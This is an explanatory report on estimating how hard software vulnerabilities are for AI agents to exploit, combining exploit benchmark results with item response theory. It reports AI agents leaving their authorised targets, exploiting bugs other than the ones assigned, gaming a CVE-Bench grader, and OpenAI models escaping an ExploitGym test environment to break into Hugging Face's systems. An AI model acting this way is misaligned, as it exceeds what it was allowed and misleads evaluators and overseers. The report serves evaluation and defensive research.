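# Predicting which software vulnerabilities AI agents can turn into working exploits

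## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the prediction problem

A software vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a program's security rules, for instance by reading another user's files or running their own code on a machine they have no right to control. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to break those rules. Writing exploits is still difficult for human specialists after decades of research. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files on their own, can now write exploits for some real vulnerabilities. They fail on many others given in the same form and with the same time limit, and it is unclear what distinguishes the vulnerabilities they can exploit from those they can't.

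Wang, Schiller and colleagues documented the split in *ExploitGym* (May 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real, already patched vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and in the Linux kernel. Each of seven agents received an input that triggers the flaw and had two hours to develop it into a working exploit, with standard defences switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and the older GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four got past 15. The successes overlap only in part:

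| Who exploited the bug within two hours | Number of bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and at least one of the five weaker agents | 44 |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 only | 47 |
| Mythos Preview and at least one weaker agent, but not GPT-5.5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 and at least one weaker agent, but not Mythos Preview | 3 |
| Mythos Preview only | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 26 |
| Weaker agents only | 4 |
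| No agent | 708 |

GPT-5.5 exploited 29 bugs that Mythos Preview missed. There should be almost no such bugs if all bugs could be ranked from easy to hard and a better agent could simply exploit harder ones. Some of the 29 are probably due to luck, since each agent had a single attempt at each task. Six-hour runs by two of the agents raised the number of bugs that at least one agent exploited from 190 to 239, leaving 659 that none exploited.

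Scores have risen since. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released to approved customers in November 2026, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). So even a specialised model fails on slightly more than half of the benchmark. The prediction problem is to tell in advance, from a bug's measurable features, whether a model will fail to exploit it. One approach is item response theory, a statistical method used in exam scoring that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale.

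### The vocabulary

A publicly disclosed vulnerability normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies a specific flaw in a specific product. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then lists it with a severity score, the affected versions and a weakness category (*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*). The categories come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each CWE category covers a kind of flaw, or bug class, and thousands of CVEs can share one. SQL injection, in which an application runs a user's text as a database command, is a bug class. Another is type confusion, in which a program handles data as if it were a different kind of object.

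A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maintainers don't know about it. Once they release a patch, it becomes an N-day. N-days stay dangerous because many machines keep running the old version, and anyone can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. They also suit benchmarks, since the flaw is already public and its location is certain. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a set of 41 V8 bugs, gives the agent the patch. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default and provide the input that triggers the bug.

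That triggering input often only crashes the program. Such a proof of concept shows that the bug is reproducible or reachable, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic put it in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Agents often trigger bugs that they fail to exploit. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 bugs in the standard runs and reached code execution on none of them, while Mythos Preview triggered 37 and reached code execution on 18. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux bugs and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026).

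An attacker gets from triggering a bug to a working exploit through a series of primitives. A primitive is a limited capability gained from a bug, such as reading memory that should be off limits, that later steps build on. Mitigations are built-in defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, address space layout randomisation shuffles where a program keeps its code and data each time it runs, so an attacker cannot count on finding anything at a fixed address.

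An agent is a language model together with the tools it can use and the control program, or scaffold, through which it acts. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools, feeds the results back and keeps track of the work so far. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in a plain scaffold of their own and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's product. The model built primitives inside V8's protective sandbox on 13 bugs in the plain scaffold, at about $51 a run, and on 20 in Codex CLI, at about $10 a run. A claim that GPT-5.5 can exploit a bug is therefore a claim about GPT-5.5 in a particular scaffold with a particular budget.

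### Four questions about one bug

"How exploitable is it?" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that answers one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

The most basic question is whether anyone could exploit the bug at all, given how the software runs. A working exploit proves that it is possible, but there is no comparable proof that it is impossible. Wang and colleagues do not have a known exploit for every task, and they acknowledge that some of their vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. The 659 bugs that no agent exploited are therefore a mixture, in unknown proportions, of bugs that are hard to exploit and bugs that cannot be exploited. A bug that looks harmless may still be exploitable. In one of their cases, the known trigger crashed only a debugging build of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the release build. GPT-5.4 turned that bug into code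 execution in 71 minutes with some of the engine's usual defences switched off, but could not do so once the researchers switched them back on. Agents' own judgments are not much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable, spent an average of 14 minutes per task and succeeded on 7 tasks. Other agents exploited many more bugs, so at least some of those judgments were presumably wrong.

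Failures on ExploitBench also turned out to reflect the limits of the agents more than the properties of the bugs. In May 2026, Mythos Preview scored 18 of 41, far ahead of every other model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% later that year.

Benchmark results directly address a separate question, whether a given agent can exploit the bug. The answer depends on the model. With the same scaffold, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux bugs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. The set-up also matters. Wang and colleagues put GPT-5.5 at 13% on ExploitGym, whereas Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the same model 25.95%. OpenAI has since moved to its own implementation, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which makes comparison with the original paper even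 harder. Results also vary by chance. On the 18 bugs where Mythos Preview reached code execution, it typically did so in two runs out of three. Some failures are unrelated to difficulty. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23.

An attacker who could exploit a bug may still not bother, because the software is rare, the victims are poor, or another way in is easier. The agents in ExploitGym behaved somewhat similarly. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the targets but used the assigned vulnerability in only 120 of them, and Mythos Preview broke into 226 but used the assigned one in 157. Often an agent found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Real attackers may likewise make little use of an exploitable bug when there is an easier one nearby.

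The last consideration is how much damage an exploit can do. ExploitGym counts only unauthorised code execution, which is among the most severe outcomes, so it cannot separate disastrous bugs from less serious ones. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures damage more directly, by the money that companies had paid for reports of each bug. Its 40 bounties range from $10 to $30,485. The size of a bounty need not match the bug's difficulty, since a one-line mistake can expose an entire customer database.

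### Who wants the prediction

Defenders don't have time to fix every bug. *Inside ExploitGym* (Decipher, 2026) describes how they write exploits in controlled environments to find out how serious a flaw is, test their defences and develop patches. AI has increased the number of bugs waiting to be fixed. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that, in a single run costing $1.2 million, OpenAI's pipeline validated and drafted patches for 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. AI has also shortened the time available to fix bugs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI found that the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000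 each.

A maintainer who knew which of fifty fixes an agent could turn into a working exploit within days would release those first. Underestimating how easily an agent can exploit a bug is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate leaves users exposed, while an overestimate only makes the maintainer rush a fix unnecessarily. A bug that is too hard for this month's agents may also be within reach of the next ones, so a defender would want a prediction to include a date as well as a margin of error.

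Benchmark designers could also use predictions to avoid tasks that every agent solves or that none can, since these don't distinguish one agent from another. Epoch AI attributes part of the early confusion over Mythos Preview to this problem. Scores on many of the tests people used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, so a large gap in exploit development hardly showed. ExploitBench has since become too easy as well. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the original but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Designers who could estimate difficulty beforehand would spend less money running tasks that are too easy or too hard. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per ExploitGym task, which comes to about $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark.

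Designers currently set difficulty mostly by judgement or by adjusting how much the agent knows. Zhang and colleagues varied the hints they gave, so that tasks ranged from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a specified one. Judgements of difficulty can be wrong. The security evaluator Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges into difficulty tiers, and in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. The tiers therefore carry some information about difficulty, but the Medium and Hard results are out of order.

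AI laboratories and government institutes want this prediction to help them judge how dangerous a model is. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release largely because of its skill at developing exploits. OpenAI sorts its models' cyber capability into levels, and the High and Critical levels carry extra precautions. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

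A success rate alone is hard to interpret. Forty per cent on one set of bugs may reflect less skill than twenty per cent on another, and evaluators can't infer from either rate what the model would do to software outside the test. If they could reliably predict a bug's difficulty from its features, they could describe which kinds of bugs a model can exploit and extend the result to untested bugs. They could also run fewer tests, which would reduce the risk of a test causing real harm. Decipher reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym with their safeguards off escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

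### Candidate predictors and their rivals

One of Lee and Brumley's research questions is which properties of a vulnerability predict how far an agent gets. The main candidates are the bug's class, the mitigations in place, and the primitive steps an exploit must complete. Bug class is the simplest to record, and on ExploitBench it was a much better predictor of how far the weaker models got than of Mythos Preview's successes. Mitigations can be switched on and off in an experiment. When Wang and colleagues switched on the standard ones and reran Mythos Preview's 157 successes, 45 still succeeded. The primitive steps are the most closely tied to the work of exploitation, but they are also the hardest to list for a bug that nobody has yet exploited.

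Existing ratings are the baseline for any prediction from these features. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10 and includes a component for how easy a bug is to exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the wild within 30 days, so it forecasts attackers' behaviour more than an agent's ability. Expert ratings, such as Irregular's SOLVE rubric, reflect a specialist's view of how hard a particular vulnerability and its exploit are.

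## How an exploitation attempt is scored

To test any of these predictors, researchers need a record of which agents exploited which bugs. Item response theory uses a response matrix, a table of agents against tasks in which each cell records a success, a failure or no attempt. Difficulty estimates come entirely from those cells, so a benchmark's definition of success can make a bug look easy or hard. Some benchmarks require a crash, some require the agent to achieve one of several attack goals, and some require proof that the agent ran unauthorized code.

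### Reproducing a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 memory-safety bugs from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the unpatched source code and a short description of the bug, and must write an input that triggers it. The researchers compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory operations and stops the program at the first violation. They then run the agent's input on the versions before and after the patch. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't, which links the crash to the flaw that the patch removed.

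The run on the patched version matters because agents produced 759 inputs that crashed it, mostly by triggering a different flaw. In 18 cases, the patch was incomplete. CyberGym also has a reference input for every task, so an agent never fails because the crash is impossible to reproduce.

CyberGym measures how hard a flaw is to reach. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reproduced 55% of the bugs whose reference input was shorter than ten bytes, but at most 15% of those whose input was longer than 100 bytes. Long inputs usually mean that the program parses something complicated, which may have little to do with what an attacker could achieve after the crash. A difficulty estimate also depends on what the evaluator reveals about the bug. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the bugs from the source code alone, 9.4% when also given the description, and 17.1% when given the patch and the crash location as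 well.

### Reaching an attack goal

Web applications rarely crash in such a convenient way. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, took 40 web vulnerabilities with critical CVSS ratings and defined eight goals that an attacker might have:

- take the site offline
- read secret files
- create a file on the server
- read a secret database table
- change the database
- log in as the administrator
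- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address

An automatic grader checks the application for eight outcomes, and any one of them counts as success. The researchers wrote or reproduced a working exploit for every task, so all 40 bugs are exploitable.

Under this rule, an agent that takes a site offline scores the same as one that takes over the administrator's account. An attack that achieves something outside the list counts as a failure, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The grader also doesn't check which bug the agent used. The general-purpose agent AutoGPT did better without a description of the vulnerability than with one, and its logs showed that it had found easier bugs than the ones described. For example, it got into a payroll application through a flaw in the login form when the task concerned a different page.

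Graders can also be wrong. An agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a relatively complex task. Inspection showed that the agent had contacted the forbidden address itself instead of making the web application do so. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang closed this loophole in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. It affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%. They also tightened the grading of nine database tasks. The old grader looked for a particular command in the database's logs, even if the database never executed it. The new one requires the agent to extract actual data, and this change cut success rates by up to 32.5%. Difficulty estimates based on the original results would have been too low for these tasks.

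### Capturing a flag in ExploitGym

An attempt succeeds in ExploitGym only if it achieves unauthorised code execution. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 bugs in ordinary userspace programs from 161 projects, 185 in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the userspace bugs come from the CyberGym collection, but Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without sanitizers, which stop a program at its first memory violation. Triggering that violation is the goal in CyberGym, but stopping there would make exploitation impossible in ExploitGym.

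For each task, the agent receives the source code and build scripts, the compiled program with its launch settings, an input that triggers the bug, and a description of the bug. It works in an isolated container with restricted network access and attacks a separate copy of the program, which it can reset. That copy holds a flag, a freshly generated secret string that no legitimate interface exposes. Submitting the correct flag shows that the agent ran code with privileges it should not have had. In the main runs, agents had one two-hour attempt per task.

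The flag alone is not enough. A judge, which is itself an AI agent, reads the full transcript and the exploit files and decides whether the exploit really used the assigned bug. It rejects runs that used a different flaw or copied a known public exploit. Only a captured flag that also passes the judge counts as a success:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Flags that the judge rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
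| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |

Newer models score much higher. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 42.4% for that model, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI tested its own two models without a time limit, so these figures are not directly comparable with the two-hour totals.

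Each of these scores is all-or-nothing. An agent that was one step from code execution when time ran out gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. ExploitBench, by contrast, gives separate credit for 16 capabilities along the way.

### Why the judge matters

The judges rejected 206 of the 575 flags in the table, or 36%. GPT-5.5 is well behind Mythos Preview on successes, but it would look nearly as capable without the judges.

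The effect on difficulty estimates is worse, because counting flags can attribute a success to the wrong bug. Suppose a task assigns a race condition, a flaw that depends on timing the attacker can't fully control, but five of seven agents capture the flag through a simpler flaw in the same program. Counting flags would make the race condition look easy to exploit, and any analysis by bug class would then understate how hard race conditions are. Even an unexploitable bug could look easy. Wang and colleagues found a few runs in which the agent decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable, then searched the program for another bug and exploited that instead.

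Models also differ in how readily they leave the assigned target. The Hugging Face break-in prompted OpenAI to build a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. In that test, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A flag count that included runs where the model left its target would partly measure this tendency.

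The stricter rule can make a bug look harder to exploit than it is. When GPT-5.5 captured a flag through another bug, ExploitGym recorded a failure on the assigned one, but the agent might have exploited that bug too had it kept trying. When estimating difficulty, it is probably better to treat these 90 cases as missing data. Leaving them out raises GPT-5.5's overall success rate only slightly, from 13.4% to 14.9%, but it could matter a lot for an individual bug with another, easily exploited bug nearby.

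This scoring relies on the judges being right, so Wang and colleagues tested two judges against runs labelled by hand. Two of the researchers labelled 59 runs and dropped one that neither could decide. They found that 30 of the remaining 58 had used the intended bug and 28 had not. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug.

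For five of the seven models, both judges scored every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of 313, and human reviewers settled the other 19. Only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, which Anthropic carried out. If that judge wrongly accepts 2 in 28 exploits of unrelated bugs, as it did in the check, then about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes are false. That is too few to change the overall findings, although 28 runs are a small sample for estimating an error rate.

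### What a failure can mean

A success is fairly unambiguous after all this checking. A failure is much less so, and most of the response matrix consists of failures.

| What happened | Extent in ExploitGym | Effect of recording an ordinary failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exploit was too hard for the agent | Unknown | None: this is what the estimate should measure |
| Time ran out | 36% of GPT-5.5's tasks, 24% of Mythos Preview's | Bugs that are slow to exploit look harder |
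| The agent refused | 36 tasks for GPT-5.4, 23 for GLM-5.1 | Bugs that prompt refusals look harder |
| The agent gave up early | Frequent for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bugs that look harmless look harder |
| The agent used another bug | 90 tasks for GPT-5.5, 69 for Mythos Preview | Bugs with easier neighbours look harder |
| Nobody can exploit the bug | Unknown | An impossible task looks like a very hard one |

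Time limits can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent V8 bugs with a cap of 300 turns, and it scored 5.5%. On the same bugs at similar settings, it scored 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. Difficulty estimates from the capped runs would therefore partly reflect the cap. Likewise, estimates from ExploitGym's main runs reflect how hard a bug is to exploit within two hours.

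Refusals are easier to handle, since an evaluator can usually recognise them in the transcript. Suppose three of seven agents exploit a bug, two try and fail, and two refuse. The success rate is 43% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out is better for predicting which bugs agents can exploit, but it isn't a complete fix. If models mostly refuse to work on bugs that look especially dangerous, the remaining results for those bugs come from a smaller and different set of agents than the results for other bugs.

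ExploitGym's main runs used special access programmes that switch off the companies' safety filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filter stopped it before it had run any commands. Because of these refusals, a response matrix built from those runs would contain no information about difficulty.

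Giving up early is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. Opus 4.7, which often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable, had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6. A statistical model fitted only to successes and failures would rate Opus 4.7 as less capable, when it may only have been less persistent.

Runs that end early without a flag could be a bigger problem than time limits, even for the strongest agents. Mythos Preview ran out of time on about 216 tasks and captured a flag on 226. If those groups don't overlap, about 456 of its runs, or roughly half of the benchmark, ended before the deadline with no flag. The same calculation gives 365 for GPT-5.5. The ExploitGym paper has no breakdown of these runs, which could include refusals and correct or mistaken judgements that a bug is unexploitable. Reading the transcripts would help tell them apart.

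Agents can also fail through clumsiness. In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues saw agents misuse their tools, explore too few options, or waste turns studying the grading server instead of attacking the application. These failures depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and a better scaffold might prevent many of them even with the same bugs.

### Bugs that nobody can exploit

Failures on bugs that cannot be exploited are the most troublesome, because these bugs look the same as very hard ones in the response matrix.

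ExploitGym contains some exploitable bugs that its first seven agents missed. If OpenAI's version of the benchmark has the same 898 tasks and the same scoring rule, GPT-6 Cyber's later score of 48.5% means about 436 exploits. Even if these include all 239 bugs that agents had exploited by May, at least 197 of the other 659 were exploitable. Whether the remaining 462 or so are exploitable is still unknown.

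A reference exploit for each task would show that the task can be solved, but writing one takes a long time. CVE-Bench's designers spent 5 to 24 hours setting up and exploiting each vulnerability. At that rate, ExploitGym's 898 bugs would take roughly 4,500 to 21,500 hours, and browser and kernel bugs probably take longer than web application bugs. Wang and colleagues also see an advantage in not having reference exploits, because models are less likely to have seen solutions in training.

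Some of the benchmark's kernel tasks do have reference exploits. They come from kernelCTF, a Google programme in which researchers submit working exploits, which the ExploitGym team cut down to inputs that only trigger the bug. An agent that fails on one of these tasks has therefore failed on a bug that can be exploited, at least under some settings. This should make difficulty estimates more trustworthy for these tasks, but the tasks cover only the kernel and include only bugs that researchers had already managed to exploit.

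Unexploitable bugs also make predictors harder to interpret. Within V8, agents succeeded more often on bugs that people had reported than on bugs found by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated bug-finding system. Wang and colleagues point out that crashes found automatically are often shallow or less directly exploitable. The source of a bug report may therefore be a better predictor of whether a bug can be exploited at all than of how hard the exploit is to write. This distinction may not matter to a defender, since the bug is less urgent for now in either case. It matters for forecasting because better agents will exploit more of the hard bugs, but no improvement will let them exploit a bug that has no possible exploit.

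## How a latent difficulty model works

Item response theory uses a response matrix to estimate an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. Both are latent, which means the evaluator can't observe them directly and infers them from the pattern of successes and failures. The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, uses only one number per agent and one per task.

### The Rasch model

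In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% at one unit below and 12% at two units below. The units are called logits, and each one multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. In exams, abilities outside the range from −3 to 3 are rare, according to NCME's *Dichotomous IRT Models* (2025).

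Here are the chances for three invented agents and three invented tasks:

| | Task 1 (difficulty −1) | Task 2 (difficulty 0) | Task 3 (difficulty 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A (ability −1) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Agent B (ability 0) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Agent C (ability 1) | 88% | 73% | 50% |

A real evaluator sees only the successes and failures, and must estimate the abilities and difficulties from them. Suppose a new agent, D, solves one of the three tasks. Its best-fitting ability is the value at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. That value is about −0.8, where D's chances of solving the three tasks are 55%, 31% and 14%, which add up to one success. Similarly, a task's best-fitting difficulty is the value at which the predicted number of agents that solve it equals the actual number. Fitting software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties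 together until the predicted and actual totals match.

D's estimated ability does not depend on which of the three tasks D solved. So if every agent attempts every task, the Rasch model ranks agents and tasks in the same order as their raw success rates. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to results from 11 agents that each made four attempts to find and repair planted vulnerabilities in 250 code repositories, and the abilities came out in the same order as the success rates. The fit also put agents and tasks on a common scale. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lowest. An estimated 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) had difficulties above the strongest agent's ability, so even this agent would probably fail them more often than not.

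The model is more useful when the matrix has missing cells. Suppose A and B attempt a fourth task while C refuses, and B and C attempt a fifth while A refuses. If exactly one of the two agents succeeds on each task, both tasks have a 50% success rate. But the Rasch difficulty is −0.5 for the fourth task and 0.5 for the fifth, because B and C are a stronger pair than A and B. An evaluator can therefore leave refusals out of the matrix and still compare the tasks fairly, provided that the tasks agents refuse aren't mainly ones they would have failed.

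A fitted difficulty summarizes outcomes, which may have causes that have little to do with the skill being tested. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that it can reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict the grader is and how familiar the agents are with the task.

### Why the scale needs an anchor

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so it doesn't change the predictions. The data therefore can't determine where zero is, and the evaluator has to choose. Wilson and De Boeck's *Descriptive and explanatory item response models* lists the usual options, which are to set zero at the average ability, the average difficulty, or the difficulty of one particular item. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero, as do Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

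With centred abilities, a task of difficulty 1 is one logit harder than a task the average agent in that study would solve half the time. If next year's agents are all two logits better and the evaluator centres the scale on them, a task at 0 moves to −2 even though the task itself hasn't changed. Difficulties from two studies can be compared only if some agents or tasks appear in both.

### Tasks that every agent fails

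Suppose that agents A, B and C all fail a task. If its difficulty is 1, the chance of three failures is 32%. The chance is 82% at a difficulty of 3 and 97% at 5, and it keeps rising as the difficulty increases. No value fits best, because a higher difficulty always fits slightly better. Likewise, if every agent solves a task, a lower difficulty always fits slightly better.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which difficulties are plausible. Krsteski and Meyer use a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. The choice of prior strongly affects the estimates. For the task that A, B and C all failed, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives a difficulty of 0.9, and one with a standard deviation of 2 gives 1.9. The lower figure implies that C had a slightly better than even chance of succeeding.

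This would be a serious problem for ExploitGym, where all seven agents failed to exploit 708 of the 898 bugs in the main runs. Refusals aside, a Rasch model would give all 708 the same difficulty, and the prior would largely determine how much harder they were rated than the rest. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* justifies moving such estimates closer to the measured range by arguing that people only put items in a test if they think them relevant, so an item's true difficulty is probably just outside that range. This is reasonable for exam questions, which someone can presumably answer, but much less convincing for a collection of bugs that may include hundreds nobody can exploit. Results from stronger agents are a better remedy than any prior, because each bug they newly exploit gets a finite difficulty.

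### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that a given gain in ability improves an agent's odds equally on every task. The two-parameter model, which *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) credits to Birnbaum (1968), drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

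Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. Agents A and C have 12% and 88% chances of solving a task with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, their chances are 38% and 62%. A bug that an agent can exploit only with lucky timing might have low discrimination, since skill would help less. A negative discrimination would mean that weaker agents do better, which could indicate a broken grader or a bug that stronger models tend to refuse to exploit.

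With the extra parameter, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the agent. In the example, the task with high discrimination is harder for A but easier for C. The extra parameter also requires more data. If seven agents each attempt a task once, an evaluator has to estimate two numbers for that task from seven outcomes, and I would not expect the discrimination estimates to be reliable.

 

Exam designers sometimes add a third parameter for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but an agent has practically no chance of guessing a random flag.

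### From describing difficulty to explaining it

Both models describe tasks without explaining them. A Rasch fit can put one bug at 0.3 and another at 2.1, but it gives no reason for the gap and no estimate for a bug that no agent has attempted. Explanatory models replace the separate difficulties with a formula based on measured features of the items. The original one is Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973, which writes difficulty as a weighted sum:

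difficulty = baseline + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Suppose the questions on a calculus exam have a baseline difficulty of −1. Needing the product rule adds 0.8, needing the chain rule adds 1.2, and including a logarithm adds 0.5. A question that needs both rules then has a difficulty of 1. A question that needs the chain rule and includes a logarithm should have a difficulty of 0.7, so a student with an ability of 1 would have a 57% chance of answering it correctly, even if nobody has tried it yet.

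Fischer's example was a calculus test with 29 questions and eight such rules. Six of the eight contributed significantly to difficulty, according to *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015). The difficulties rebuilt from the rules had a correlation of 0.87 with the ordinary Rasch difficulties, so the rules accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Other tests have been less predictable. Baghaei and Kubinger's four features explained only 34% of the variation in a 12-question English reading test. In another reading test, for teachers, features of the text and questions explained about 65%, according to *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013).

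Fischer's formula implies that two questions with the same features are equally hard, which De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls unrealistic. Later versions therefore add an error term, a random amount by which each item is harder or easier than its features predict. De Boeck tried this on a questionnaire in which 316 students said whether they would curse, scold or shout in various frustrating situations. An item's difficulty was how reluctant people were to agree with it. The features explained 87.5% of the variation in difficulty between the 24 items, and the error term had a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. If the features predicted a 50% chance that someone would agree with an item, the actual chance would usually be between 40% and 60%. If the features had explained only 34% of the variation, that range would have been about 29% to 71%.

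The error term also made the weights much less certain. The standard error on the difference between wanting to do something and actually doing it rose from 0.06 to 0.15. The plain model treats thousands of answers as evidence about the weights, but there are only 24 items for learning how features relate to difficulty. The same limit would apply to exploitation. Running more agents on ExploitBench's 41 bugs would give a more precise estimate of each bug's difficulty, but there would still be only 41 bugs for estimating the effects of their features.

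### What the features of a bug would be

To apply this to exploitation, an evaluator would fill in a table with a row for each task and a column for each feature. A column for type confusion, for example, would contain 1 for tasks with that bug class and 0 for all others. Its weight would be the number of logits by which type confusion is harder or easier than a chosen baseline class.

A mitigation column would contain 1 if the defence was on during the attempt. The same bug with the defence on and off would count as two tasks with otherwise identical features. Exam researchers do the same with questions that appear at different positions in different booklets, to test whether tiredness makes later questions harder. The evaluator needs both versions because a feature's weight can't be estimated if its value is the same in every task. ExploitGym's main runs kept the standard defences off throughout,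 so the effect of those defences can't be estimated from them.

For primitive steps, the columns could record how many limited capabilities an exploit has to build before it reaches code execution, or only whether it needs each kind. Fischer first counted how often a question used each rule, but the rules that recurred got negative weights, as if repetition made questions easier. He concluded that students who had mastered a rule could reuse it without added difficulty. When he switched to recording only whether a question needed each rule, all the weights were positive. Kubinger later found that counts could work too. For exploits, an evaluator would probably have to try both.

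The table's entries can be wrong because experts assign them by judgement, as Baghaei and Kubinger stress. They cite simulations by Baker (1993) in which wrong entries distorted the weights, especially when most of the table was zeros. For bugs, the entries for primitive steps would be the least certain.

### Fitting once or twice

An evaluator can estimate the weights jointly with the abilities or in two stages. Joint fitting puts the weighted sum into the Rasch formula and finds the abilities and weights that best match the response matrix. The two-stage method first fits an ordinary Rasch model, then runs a regression that predicts the resulting difficulties from the features. The regression often penalizes large weights, which stops it from fitting noise when there are many features and few tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Psychometrics* that two stages worked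 better than joint fitting for coding agents.

Two-stage fitting is simple, and it allows for difficulty that the features don't fully explain. But an ordinary regression treats every difficulty estimate as equally precise. A task with two attempts counts as much as one with fifty, and a task that every agent failed is included even though its estimate comes mostly from the prior. With ExploitGym's main runs, nearly four fifths of the regression's data points would be tasks like this.

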